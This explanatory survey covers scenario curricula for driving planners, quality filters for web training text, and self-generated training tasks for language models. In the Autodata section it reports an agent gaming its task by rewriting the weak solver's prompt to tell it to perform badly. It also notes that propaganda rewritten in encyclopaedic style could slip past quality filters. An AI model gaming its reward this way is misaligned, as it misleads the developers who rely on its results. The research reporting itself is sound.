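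Concentrating on too few scenarios also slowed improvements in safety. In one test, the system could replay only the 100 highest-scoring scenarios out of 1,000. The planner reached a high success rate quickly, but through the first 600 updates it collided and left the road more often than with the full set. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to the scenarios outside the top 100, where many of the remaining safety failures occurred. The difference later disappeared.

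In the largest experiment, with 80,000 scenarios, choosing the scenes with the most vehicles worked as well as the curriculum based on the best score, and it required no trained selector. That experiment had only two training runs per method, so small differences in its results mean little. The same rule was a poor choice with 1,000 scenarios, where the curriculum needed 66% less training to reach the same success rate. A vehicle count is still worth trying before building anything more complicated.

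The curricula also made the planners drive less like people in some respects. Koprulu and colleagues compared the planners with recorded driving on standard realism measures, where higher scores mean a closer match. Uniform sampling scored 0.689 overall, and the seven curricula scored between 0.628 and 0.657. The gap came mainly from map-based measures, such as how close vehicles came to the edge of the road. Uniform sampling scored 0.90 on the measure of leaving the road, and learnability scored 0.69. The methods scored about the same on the collision measure.

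The reward didn't include realism, so nothing in training corrected this drift. Human-like driving matters for safety because other drivers have to anticipate what the car will do. The two scores based on departures from recorded driving didn't solve the problem either, because they changed which scenarios the planner trained on but didn't reward it for driving more like the recordings.

### Dangerous scenarios that the planner can survive

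Even a large fleet records few serious conflicts, so researchers also create them by altering recorded traffic. An adversarial generator changes the path of a nearby vehicle to make a collision more likely. As with generated mazes, some of the resulting scenarios have no solution, such as when a car in the next lane swerves into the side of the planner's car. A planner that trains on many such scenarios may become overly cautious everywhere.

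Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained their generator to produce scenarios in which a collision could be avoided. For each recorded scene, the generator proposed 32 paths for the other vehicle. A rule-based driver then tried to complete each version without a collision, knowing where every vehicle would go. The researchers used the results to train the generator, making paths that let this driver avoid a collision more likely. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, about 4% to 0.1% of those tested. The average time to collision at the most dangerous moment hardly changed, at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios were still dangerous.

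The researchers also trained a model to predict the planner's current chance of success in each scenario. Its inputs are the planner's actions in 149 standard situations and the planner's intended actions at important moments in the scenario. The system samples each scenario in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. This favours scenarios that the planner always fails, so the method relies on those scenarios being solvable. In the 10% of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure, the planner failed 88.5% of the time.

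The last column of the table shows how many training steps the planner took to bring its crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

| Training scenarios | Sampling | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | Random | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
| Ordinary adversarial | Random | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,002 |
| Solvable adversarial | Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 692,842 |
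| Solvable adversarial | Past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,249 |
| Solvable adversarial | Predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,274 |

The complete method used 40.6% fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training. Its crash rate in normal traffic was also about a quarter lower, but the test set had only 98 scenarios, so the difference is about four scenarios. The effect of making scenarios solvable is less certain, because the drop from 16.0% to 14.8% is smaller than the variation between training runs.

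A scenario counts as solvable if the rule-based driver survives it, and this test can be wrong in both directions. The driver brakes for threats from the front or side, accelerates away from threats behind when the road ahead is clear, and otherwise steers along its lane. A scenario survivable only by swerving would therefore count as unsolvable, and the generator would learn to avoid it. The driver also has access to every other vehicle's future path, so some scenarios that it survives may be impossible for a planner that has to predict those paths.

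### Choosing scenarios by their gradients

All the selectors above rely on failures, rewards or visible features of the traffic. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) instead scores scenarios by how closely their gradients match a target gradient from held-out driving data. The paper uses these scores to give some scenarios up to three times the weight of others when training a planner that accounts for how other drivers will respond. The table shows the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three training runs.

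| Training method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted | 1.70 m |
| Equal weights | 1.77 m |
| Weighted by visible difficulty | 1.82 m |
| Self-paced, by loss | 2.00 m |

Visible difficulty, a measure that combined features such as the number of nearby vehicles and the time to a possible collision, had almost no correlation with the gradient score (−0.014). In one example, a turn with few vehicles nearby had a high gradient score, while a scene with many cars in parallel lanes had a low one because the cars all moved predictably. The scenes that look difficult to people may therefore not be the ones the planner needs to be trained on.

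The evidence that gradient weighting improves planning is weak. Gradient weighting beat weighting by visible difficulty in all three runs (p = 0.021, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance), but it did not clearly beat equal weighting (p = 0.54), which produced the best single run.

According to the paper's text, scenarios whose gradients match the target get high scores, but a minus sign in the formula would give them low scores. If the code followed the formula, the method gave more weight to the wrong scenarios.

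Training on only the top-scoring fifth of the scenarios more than doubled the error, to 3.69 metres, whereas Waymo's planner did well when trained on the hardest tenth of its data. Dataset size may explain much of the difference. A fifth of Li and colleagues' dataset is about 1,000 scenarios, while a tenth of Waymo's is about 500,000 segments, which leaves room for far more variety. The reversed sign, if it was in the code, could also explain the result. With a small pool, it is safer to reweight the scenarios than to discard any.

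### From simulation to the road

None of these studies tested its planner on a road. In Waymo's study, the best schedule still had a collision rate of 1.25%, or about one collision for every 13 minutes of simulated driving, compared with one every 11 minutes for the planner trained on all the data. These were research planners under simplified conditions, so neither figure applies to Waymo's cars. A 15% improvement at that level is weak evidence of how much the method would help a system whose remaining failures are much rarer and may have different causes.

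The simulator also adds errors, because in the main tests the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and couldn't brake or steer to avoid the planner. To check this, Bronstein and colleagues used a separately trained model to control some of the other vehicles in busier scenes. The planner trained on the fixed hard-weighted mix still collided less than the one trained on a random tenth (1.16% against 1.47%), but it also covered less of the recorded distance (75.5% against 84.6%). A car that makes less progress has fewer chances to hit something, so some of the improvement may have come from slower driving.

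Li and colleagues' test is further from real driving because it only compares planned paths with recorded ones. The planner's mistakes, such as drifting towards the edge of the lane, never affect the situations it faces next.

Confirming a gain of this size on the road would take a lot of driving. For a 15% reduction in crashes to be twice its standard error, the old planner would have to record about 330 crashes and the new one about 280 over the same distance. If the old planner crashed once every million miles, each would have to drive about 330 million miles. Simulation avoids this problem because tests can be repeated many times, and Waymo's researchers ran 3.2 million simulated segments for each main sampling scheme. A company could compare its crash record before and after it introduced mining, but it would probably have changed its sensors, software and routes in the meantime.

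Bronstein and colleagues also propose using the difficulty model to find places where difficult situations are common, so that a fleet can collect more data there. They suggest storing fewer of the easy recordings, since a planner trained on a well-chosen tenth of the data did better than one trained on all of it.

Collecting more data in difficult places carries little risk if ordinary collection continues. Deleting low-scoring recordings is riskier because the scores reflect only collisions and near-misses by earlier planners in simulation. They don't account for the severity of a collision, traffic violations or passenger discomfort. If a later planner fails in a situation that earlier planners handled well, the recordings needed to correct it may already be gone. Keeping a random sample of the low-scoring segments would take some storage but let developers check later whether the selector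 was right to score them low.

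## What do quality filters keep and discard from web text?

Developers of language models already discard most of their candidate text. It usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of repeated boilerplate, computer code and pornography. Simple rules remove some of this, for example by dropping pages with too many duplicated lines. A quality filter then selects the training text from the remaining pages, and in the two best-known examples it keeps about a tenth of them. Rejected pages are never sampled, so importance weights can't restore them later.

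### Grading a sample to score the whole crawl

Running a large model on every page is expensive, so developers usually have it grade a sample and train a much smaller model to predict the grades. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this method was used to build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web text.

1. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, graded 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, to keep it from favouring highly technical pages.
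2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these grades. It has two parts, an embedding model that turns a page into a list of numbers and a linear formula that turns those numbers into a score.
3. The classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb collection, and the researchers kept pages that scored at least 3.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the text. Lowering the threshold to 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). On the 50,000 graded pages held back for testing, the classifier's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines the share of kept pages that were suitable with the share of suitable pages that the classifier found. Llama's grades were treated as correct, so the score measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, not whether the pages are educational.

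Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built the DCLM dataset with a filter that used no grades. The filter was fastText, a simple and very fast classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 good examples from the same number of random web pages. The good examples were questions and instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples.

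They also compared this filter with several others by training identical models with 1.4 billion parameters. The score averages 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

| Filter applied after the simple rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Pages that a language model judges useful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
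| fastText | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples also mattered. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with DCLM's examples and 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples. Keeping the top 15% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7.

### The case for filtering

Filtering can raise a model's scores and greatly reduce the training it needs. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33% for the same model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model passed 33% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while reaching that level took about 300 billion tokens of the next-best dataset.

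Scoring the 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Li and colleagues estimate that training one 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens takes 7,300 hours. The filter therefore takes less computing time than one medium-sized training run, and other developers can reuse its output.

DCLM's largest model scored 64% on MMLU with 40% less training compute than MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, which it beat by 6.6 points. But the training recipes also differed, and the DCLM model had extra mathematics and code. In a fairer comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 280 billion tokens, the one trained on DCLM text scored 50.8% on MMLU and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%.

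Having a language model judge every page can be worth the compute. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether each page contained useful information and used the probability of "yes" as the score. An 800-million-parameter model trained on the highest-scoring 60% of a web dataset reached the same result up to 70% faster than one trained on all of it. Training repeatedly on only the top 10% still gave better results than using the full dataset.

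These gains partly reflect the choice of tests, since a filter that favours educational text should help most on exam questions. The FineWeb researchers chose a threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on such questions and on other tests, including one of common sense. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but the model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting text from general web pages, Reddit and tweets in African American English. A developer building a tutoring system might accept that trade-off, but it's a poor one for a system that has to understand informal messages.

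### Open pipelines in 2026

Current open projects have applied the same method to other languages. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a small Hindi model, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on Portuguese models, both used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to grade pages for educational value and toxicity, then trained small classifiers in their own languages to predict those grades. The Hindi project graded 320,000 pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) adapted the FineWeb-Edu classifier to German.

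Newer classifiers also cover more languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes replacing separate classifiers for 20 languages with one that supports more than 100.

Some projects have replaced the single score with several. The German project *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scored coherence, information value and educational quality separately. *propella-1* (2026), which labels many properties of each document, argues that one number can't separate a text's type from its quality. It also cites a finding that standard rules, applied before any classifier, remove 18% of high-quality tokens.

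### Removing bad pages rather than finding the best ones

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that these gains largely do not come from the filter finding web pages that resemble the good examples. They trained filters on several sets of good examples, applied them to a large web collection, and then trained 350-million-parameter models on different shares of the top-scoring pages.

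Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to school science questions. If the filter worked by finding pages similar to the good examples, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting those examples. For most sets of good examples, the models' predictions improved at first, then got worse as filtering became stricter. For two sets, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the examples than a model trained on unfiltered text.

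The reason is that the classifier learns a ratio. If a kind of page has frequency H in the good set and W in the web collection, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers from each gives it the score

H / (H + W)

Suppose one kind of page appears 2 times per million pages in the good set and 0.1 times per million on the web, giving it a score of 0.95. Another kind is five times as common in the good set, at 10 per million, but appears 5 times per million on the web, so it scores only 0.67. The filter ranks the first kind higher because it is less like ordinary web text, even though the second is more typical of the good set.

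The researchers checked this by dividing one good set into ten groups by classifier score. With stricter filtering, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at the bottom one. The bottom group looked most like ordinary web text, which suggests that the good set itself contained poor pages. The filter had in effect discarded that group too.

Another method picks web pages so that the whole mix resembles the good set. Training on that mix made models better at predicting the good set. But when the good set was OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers, those models did worse on the science questions than models trained on filtered text.

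Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and they advise against using them to select only a tiny top subset. They also report that filtered text can be better than the "good" set used to train the filter. They built a large good set from the top 20% of web pages, trained a second classifier on it, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on this 1% answered 53.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the whole 20%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the larger set was itself filtered web text, not text that people had carefully written or chosen.

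The researchers also tested whether the classifier's scores measure quality at all. If they did, training on higher-scoring text should also help a model predict lower-scoring text. As a control, the researchers scrambled the word order in a known share of documents. Models trained on less scrambled mixes usually predicted the more scrambled mixes better than models trained on the more scrambled mixes did, so the test could detect a real difference in quality. The classifier's scores showed no such pattern. Models trained on pages with average scores even predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the average pages were more varied.

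It is unclear how much text a developer should keep. A figure caption in the paper says the best share to keep depends on the available compute, but the accompanying text says no clear trend remains after allowing for noise. The experiments also used no repeated text. In practice, a longer training run may use up a strictly filtered set and have to repeat it, so developers with more compute have a reason to filter less.

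### Document length as a shortcut

A classifier may separate the good examples from web text by any difference between them, including one unrelated to quality. Texts in OpenOrca, for example, are shorter than typical web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues plotted the length of the pages that each filter kept and found that the filter trained on OpenOrca scored short pages higher. A filter trained on a different set of good examples didn't, so the bias toward short pages came from the examples, not from the method in general.

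Requiring the good examples to have a minimum length didn't remove the preference. It disappeared only when the bad examples were random web pages of matching length, so that length no longer separated the two groups.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a fastText filter gave well-written, informative pages almost no chance of being high quality. The paper suggests that the filter had learned to treat the format of a news article, or anything not written as questions and answers, as a sign of poor text.

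### Encyclopaedic style and manipulation

Style can raise a page's score even if its information stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia. The last column gives the share of pages that originally scored 2 or less but reached the threshold of 3 after rewriting.

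| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its detailed results. Either is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas.

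Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can turn a badly formatted page into readable prose. The language model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. No models were trained on the rewritten pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pages would have been useful training text.

Part of the problem comes from the large model's grades. Three people graded each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

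Anyone who wants to get propaganda or false medical advice into a training set can exploit this by having a language model rewrite it in an encyclopaedic style, which costs little. The filter doesn't check whether a page is true, but the attacker still has to get the page into the crawl and past the other rules.

Quality filters put ordinary writers at a disadvantage. A mechanic's forum post on how to fix a brake may score lower than an encyclopaedia article that gives the same facts. The filter would then remove a useful explanation and an example of how people normally talk about brakes.

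### Whose writing gets through

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from its published description. They used Wikipedia, books and popular online articles as examples of high-quality text. They then applied the filter to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and compared the scores with census data.

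Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but the separate effects were modest. Doubling local home values raised the average score by 1 percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Newspapers in entirely urban counties scored about 7 points higher than those in entirely rural ones. Together, the measured features of schools and places explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

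Topic mattered more. Compared with opinion articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. OpenOrca produced the opposite length preference, which is further evidence that such preferences depend on the good examples.

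The scores also had little relation to other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sources. For essays from an English-language exam, the assigned question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

Later filters also favour some topics, so filter preferences are not limited to GPT-3 or to school newspapers. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that its educational filter increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. *AboutMe* (2024) examined English filters by grouping websites according to how their creators describe themselves. According to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), removal rates differed by topic and by region of the world.

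In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic detector to search 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. They found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Most of the 16 filters they tested were also more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language, especially in social media posts and song lyrics.

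The exact percentages are unreliable because the detector makes many mistakes. Native speakers found features of African American Language in only 45% of the documents the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rap artists' names. Some of the drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from removing junk the detector had mislabelled. The direction of the result is still credible because it agrees with the tests of individual filters and with the poorer predictions on tweets.

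### Strict filters in smaller languages

A developer working in English can discard nine-tenths of the web text and still have over a trillion tokens. Most languages have far less text to filter. Arabic is the sixth most spoken language but appears in only about 0.6% of Common Crawl's pages, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025).

Strict filtering leaves less text, so the model has to train on the same pages repeatedly. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained models on 103 billion tokens and repeated text at most twice in most languages. Arabic needed ten copies of the text when the filter kept 10%, and five when it kept 20%. Repetition can be worthwhile. *Repetition over Diversity* found that German models learned more from repeating a small, strictly filtered set than from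 seeing a larger set once. But the model sees fewer writers and subjects, and each page the filter keeps by mistake makes up a larger share of the training data.

Filtering rules developed for English may also help less for other languages. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained Arabic models on text from successive stages of a pipeline adapted from FineWeb. Average accuracy was 33.6% on raw text, 34.0% after applying half the rules, 33.7% after applying all of them, and 34.0% after also removing near-duplicates. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

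### Removing harmful text on purpose

Developers also filter text to keep models from learning something harmful. The simplest method is a list of forbidden words. To remove offensive material, the filter for C4, a widely used collection of English web text, dropped every page that contained even one word from such a list.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined what the list had removed. Only 31% of the discarded pages in a large sample were mainly sexual, and others dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. It removed 42% of documents that a detector classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues found this kind of detector unreliable, though the gap is very large.

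A classifier can consider context, as the toxicity graders for Hindi and Portuguese are meant to do, but it still makes errors. These matter most when the target is rare, as with instructions for making a biological weapon. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 contain such instructions. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would remove 9,900 dangerous pages and about 10 million harmless ones. The harmless pages removed are only 1% of the crawl, but they would probably be concentrated in related subjects such as virology and vaccine research. Rereading the flagged pages with a larger model would recover many of the harmless ones, using about a hundredth of the compute needed to run that model on the whole crawl.

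The safety argument for accepting some of this loss is that a model can't reproduce information it never learned. If it has learned dangerous instructions, a user may find a way around its refusal to repeat them. Filtering protects less when the model can search the web or read documents supplied by a user, because it can then get the missing information after training. The 100 pages that the classifier missed would also remain in the training text, and a strict quality filter applied afterwards might keep them if they were written like a textbook.

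## Can a model write the training cases itself?

A filter can only select from text that already exists. If the pool has too few cases at the right level for the learner, a developer can have a model write more. Most systems that do this use the same loop.

1. A model, usually called the proposer or challenger, writes a case.
2. The system checks that the case is valid and has a solution.
3. The learner attempts the case several times, which shows how hard it is.
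4. The system keeps cases in the useful range, usually those the learner solves some of the time, and discards the rest.
5. The learner trains on the cases that remain, and the loop starts again with the updated learner.

A model can write training cases and measure their difficulty without human help. Measuring difficulty requires a source of truth outside the model, such as the result of running a program, because the model may not detect faults in the questions it writes.

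### What happens without the check

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much this step matters. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. The check ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or gave different outputs. The researchers rewarded predictions either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with the model's other 15 answers to the same question. Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly.

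| Reward for a prediction | Accuracy with the check | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the real output | 71% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Agrees with the model's other answers | 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |

Without the check, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so even the real output taught the model little. When the model was rewarded for agreement among its answers, all 16 became the same wrong answer and received the full reward.

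With the check in place, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding answers that matched the program's real output. One of these runs worked without using real outputs in any reward. The only outside information was that every program had a single definite output.

The check has to be strict. Accuracy was still 65% when the check let through a fifth of the faulty programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let through two-fifths. A broader set of tests did not reveal this failure, since the model scored 33% on them after training and 31% before. Rad and colleagues' result for fixed tasks would not predict a collapse at that error rate. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, in which faulty programs in the pool also change what the model writes next.

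Learning eventually levelled off even with the strictest check, which gave the best final accuracy. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the pool, because the model had run out of new problems at the right level. Relaxing the check didn't help, and the researchers suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

### Autodata

Many useful questions have no program that can check the answer. *Autodata*, a system from Meta, uses source documents and a stronger model instead. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, describe an agent that directs four other models:

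- a challenger, which reads a document and writes a question, usually with a reference answer and a rubric (a list of weighted marking criteria)
- a weak solver, which is the learner
- a strong solver
- a judge, which marks both solvers' answers and checks the question itself.

In the main experiments, the weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B and the strong one was Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 100 times as many parameters. Kimi-K2.6, a model from another developer, directed the process, wrote the questions and marked the answers.

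The first task was to answer questions about computer science papers. Each solver attempted each question three times. The system kept a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak solver averaged under 50% and the gap between them was at least 20 points. Otherwise the agent sent the challenger feedback on what had gone wrong, and the challenger tried a different angle. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the weak solver, and in 13% the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably. More than 10,000 papers yielded 1,300 questions after a final quality check.

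In the baseline, the same challenger reasoned about each question before writing it but got no feedback from the solvers. The two solvers scored nearly the same on these questions, 68% and 70%, compared with 46% and 77% on Autodata's questions.

Legal questions had the opposite problem. The baseline's questions were so hard that the weak solver averaged 16% and often scored zero on every attempt, which leaves reinforcement learning with no signal. Kulikov and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that looked at how much the weak solver's scores varied. The accepted questions were easier, with a weak-solver average of 28%, and the gap between the solvers narrowed from 56 to 42 points. Finding questions that the learner sometimes answers well is therefore a better general rule than keeping only what the strong solver can do.

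The researchers then trained the weak solver on equal numbers of questions from each method. The answers in the third task are mathematical objects, such as formulas.

| Test | No extra training | Baseline questions | Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, baseline's questions | 63.0% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Computer science, Autodata's questions | 36.6% | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| PRBench-Legal | 28.0% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
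| PRBench-Legal, hard subset | 16.7% | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Principia (mathematics and physics) | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

The legal results are the strongest evidence because PRBench is an existing benchmark and GPT-5, which played no part in the training, marked the answers in the table. The trained model also beat the untrained strong solver, which scored 40.4% on the full test. In computer science, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the test questions, gave the training rewards and marked the final answers, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly.

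On Principia, the advantage over the baseline is less than half a point. Some of the improvement came from shorter reasoning. Of the answers that changed from wrong to right on Autodata's own mathematics questions, 55% were cases where the untrained model had run out of space before finishing.

Autodata used more computation to produce the same number of questions, because it ran several rounds of solving and judging for each one it kept. It is unclear whether a developer would do better to use that computation to produce a larger number of simpler questions.

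The strong solver also limits what the learner can practise. Under the computer science rule, the system discards a question that neither solver can answer, even if it is valid and important. Agreement among the challenger, the strong solver and the judge is weaker evidence than a program's output, since all three could share a mistake.

The agents sometimes cheated. For example, one changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without improving the question, so Kulikov and colleagues restricted what the agents could do. Some accepted questions also tested particular numbers from a paper instead of reasoning that would apply elsewhere.

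In a further experiment, another set of agents repeatedly rewrote the data agent's own instructions. After 233 attempts, 126 of them accepted, the share of computer science questions that separated the solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. These percentages measure how many questions met the criteria, not how well a learner did after training on them, although the paper's abstract calls the increase an even larger gain in performance.

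### One model as both proposer and solver

Other systems have no stronger model to rely on. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give that answer, the challenger's reward is

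1 − 2 · |p̂ − 1/2|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when five of the ten attempts agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. In each round, the challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven attempts agree.

p̂ measures how often the attempts agree, not how often they are correct. If six of the ten attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the label, and training rewards it and penalises any correct answer. This becomes more likely as the problems get harder. According to VentureBeat, the share of labels that a stronger language model judged correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

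The table shows the solver's average score on mathematics tests after each round.

| Solver size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Scores then levelled off or fell, though this happened later for the largest model, and every model stayed well above its starting point. Wrong labels probably contribute to the decline, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model was still improving in round three, when over a third of its labels were wrong.

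The abstract of *R-Zero* also reports a gain of 7.54 points in general reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter model. The project page shows that this figure comes from an average that includes the mathematics score. The paper's current results show a gain of 4.8 points for general reasoning alone.

Absolute Zero, another 2025 system, avoids voted labels by writing only coding tasks, which it checks by running Python. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero scored higher on mathematics for all four models tested, by about one point on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model (53.7 against 52.7). On general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored clearly higher for one of the four (16.0 against 11.1). A reliable check therefore doesn't guarantee better results on other subjects, perhaps because requiring one limits what the proposer can ask about.

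Later systems have tried other sources of truth. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses mathematical optimisation software to check the proposed problems, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples and adds human-written problems to the training set.

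Some models improve over the few rounds that researchers usually test. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model trained on images and text improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds. However, that model was labelling existing questions, so no challenger was making them harder to label.

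### Computing the answer key

*ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to office-style tasks, in which an agent works with files and runs commands. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the tasks, attempts them and reviews its own failures.

For one of its two kinds of task, the model writes a program that creates the files and computes the answer from them, instead of writing the answer key directly. If the task is to reconcile two sets of invoices, for example, the program generates both sets and calculates the discrepancy. A separate document contains any rule that the agent couldn't work out from the files, such as how to round.

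The system then filters the tasks. Each task's checker must accept a reference solution and reject the untouched files, so that the agent can't earn a reward for doing nothing. The agent attempts each remaining task eight times, and the system keeps those the agent solved one to five times. After training, the agent attempts a separate set of tasks and summarises why it failed, and the next round of tasks targets those weaknesses.

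The table compares the result after three rounds with ClawGym, an earlier method that relied on stronger outside models.

| Benchmark | Before training | ClawGym | ClawLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 46.3 | 52.6 | 57.2 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | 69.3 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ClawGym-Bench | 67.6 | 61.9 | 68.4 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are substantial, but the gain on the third is less than one point on 200 tasks. Performance levelled off around the third round on the last two benchmarks but kept rising on SkillsBench, which covers more professions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a broader range of subjects takes longer to exhaust.

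Smaller models also trained on the same tasks. One with 4 billion parameters improved from 32.4 to 48.0 on Claw-Eval-Live, compared with 36.8 when it trained on ClawGym's data. But the ClawLoop version used reinforcement learning and the ClawGym version used supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task quality.

Checking tasks this way takes a lot of compute. Each round took 2,375 GPU-hours, including 984 for the attempts that measured difficulty. Training took 850 GPU-hours.

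### Adding requirements to existing prompts

A developer can also start with prompts that people wrote and make them harder as the learner improves. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, applied this to general instructions, where a language model marks each response against a rubric.

At the start of each pass through the data, a tutor model compares two of the learner's responses to a prompt. If they are equally good and neither has a meaningful weakness, the prompt is too easy to teach the learner much, so the tutor adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. For example, if the prompt asks for a packing list for Iceland, the tutor might add that everything must fit in hand luggage. It can add another requirement on the next pass.

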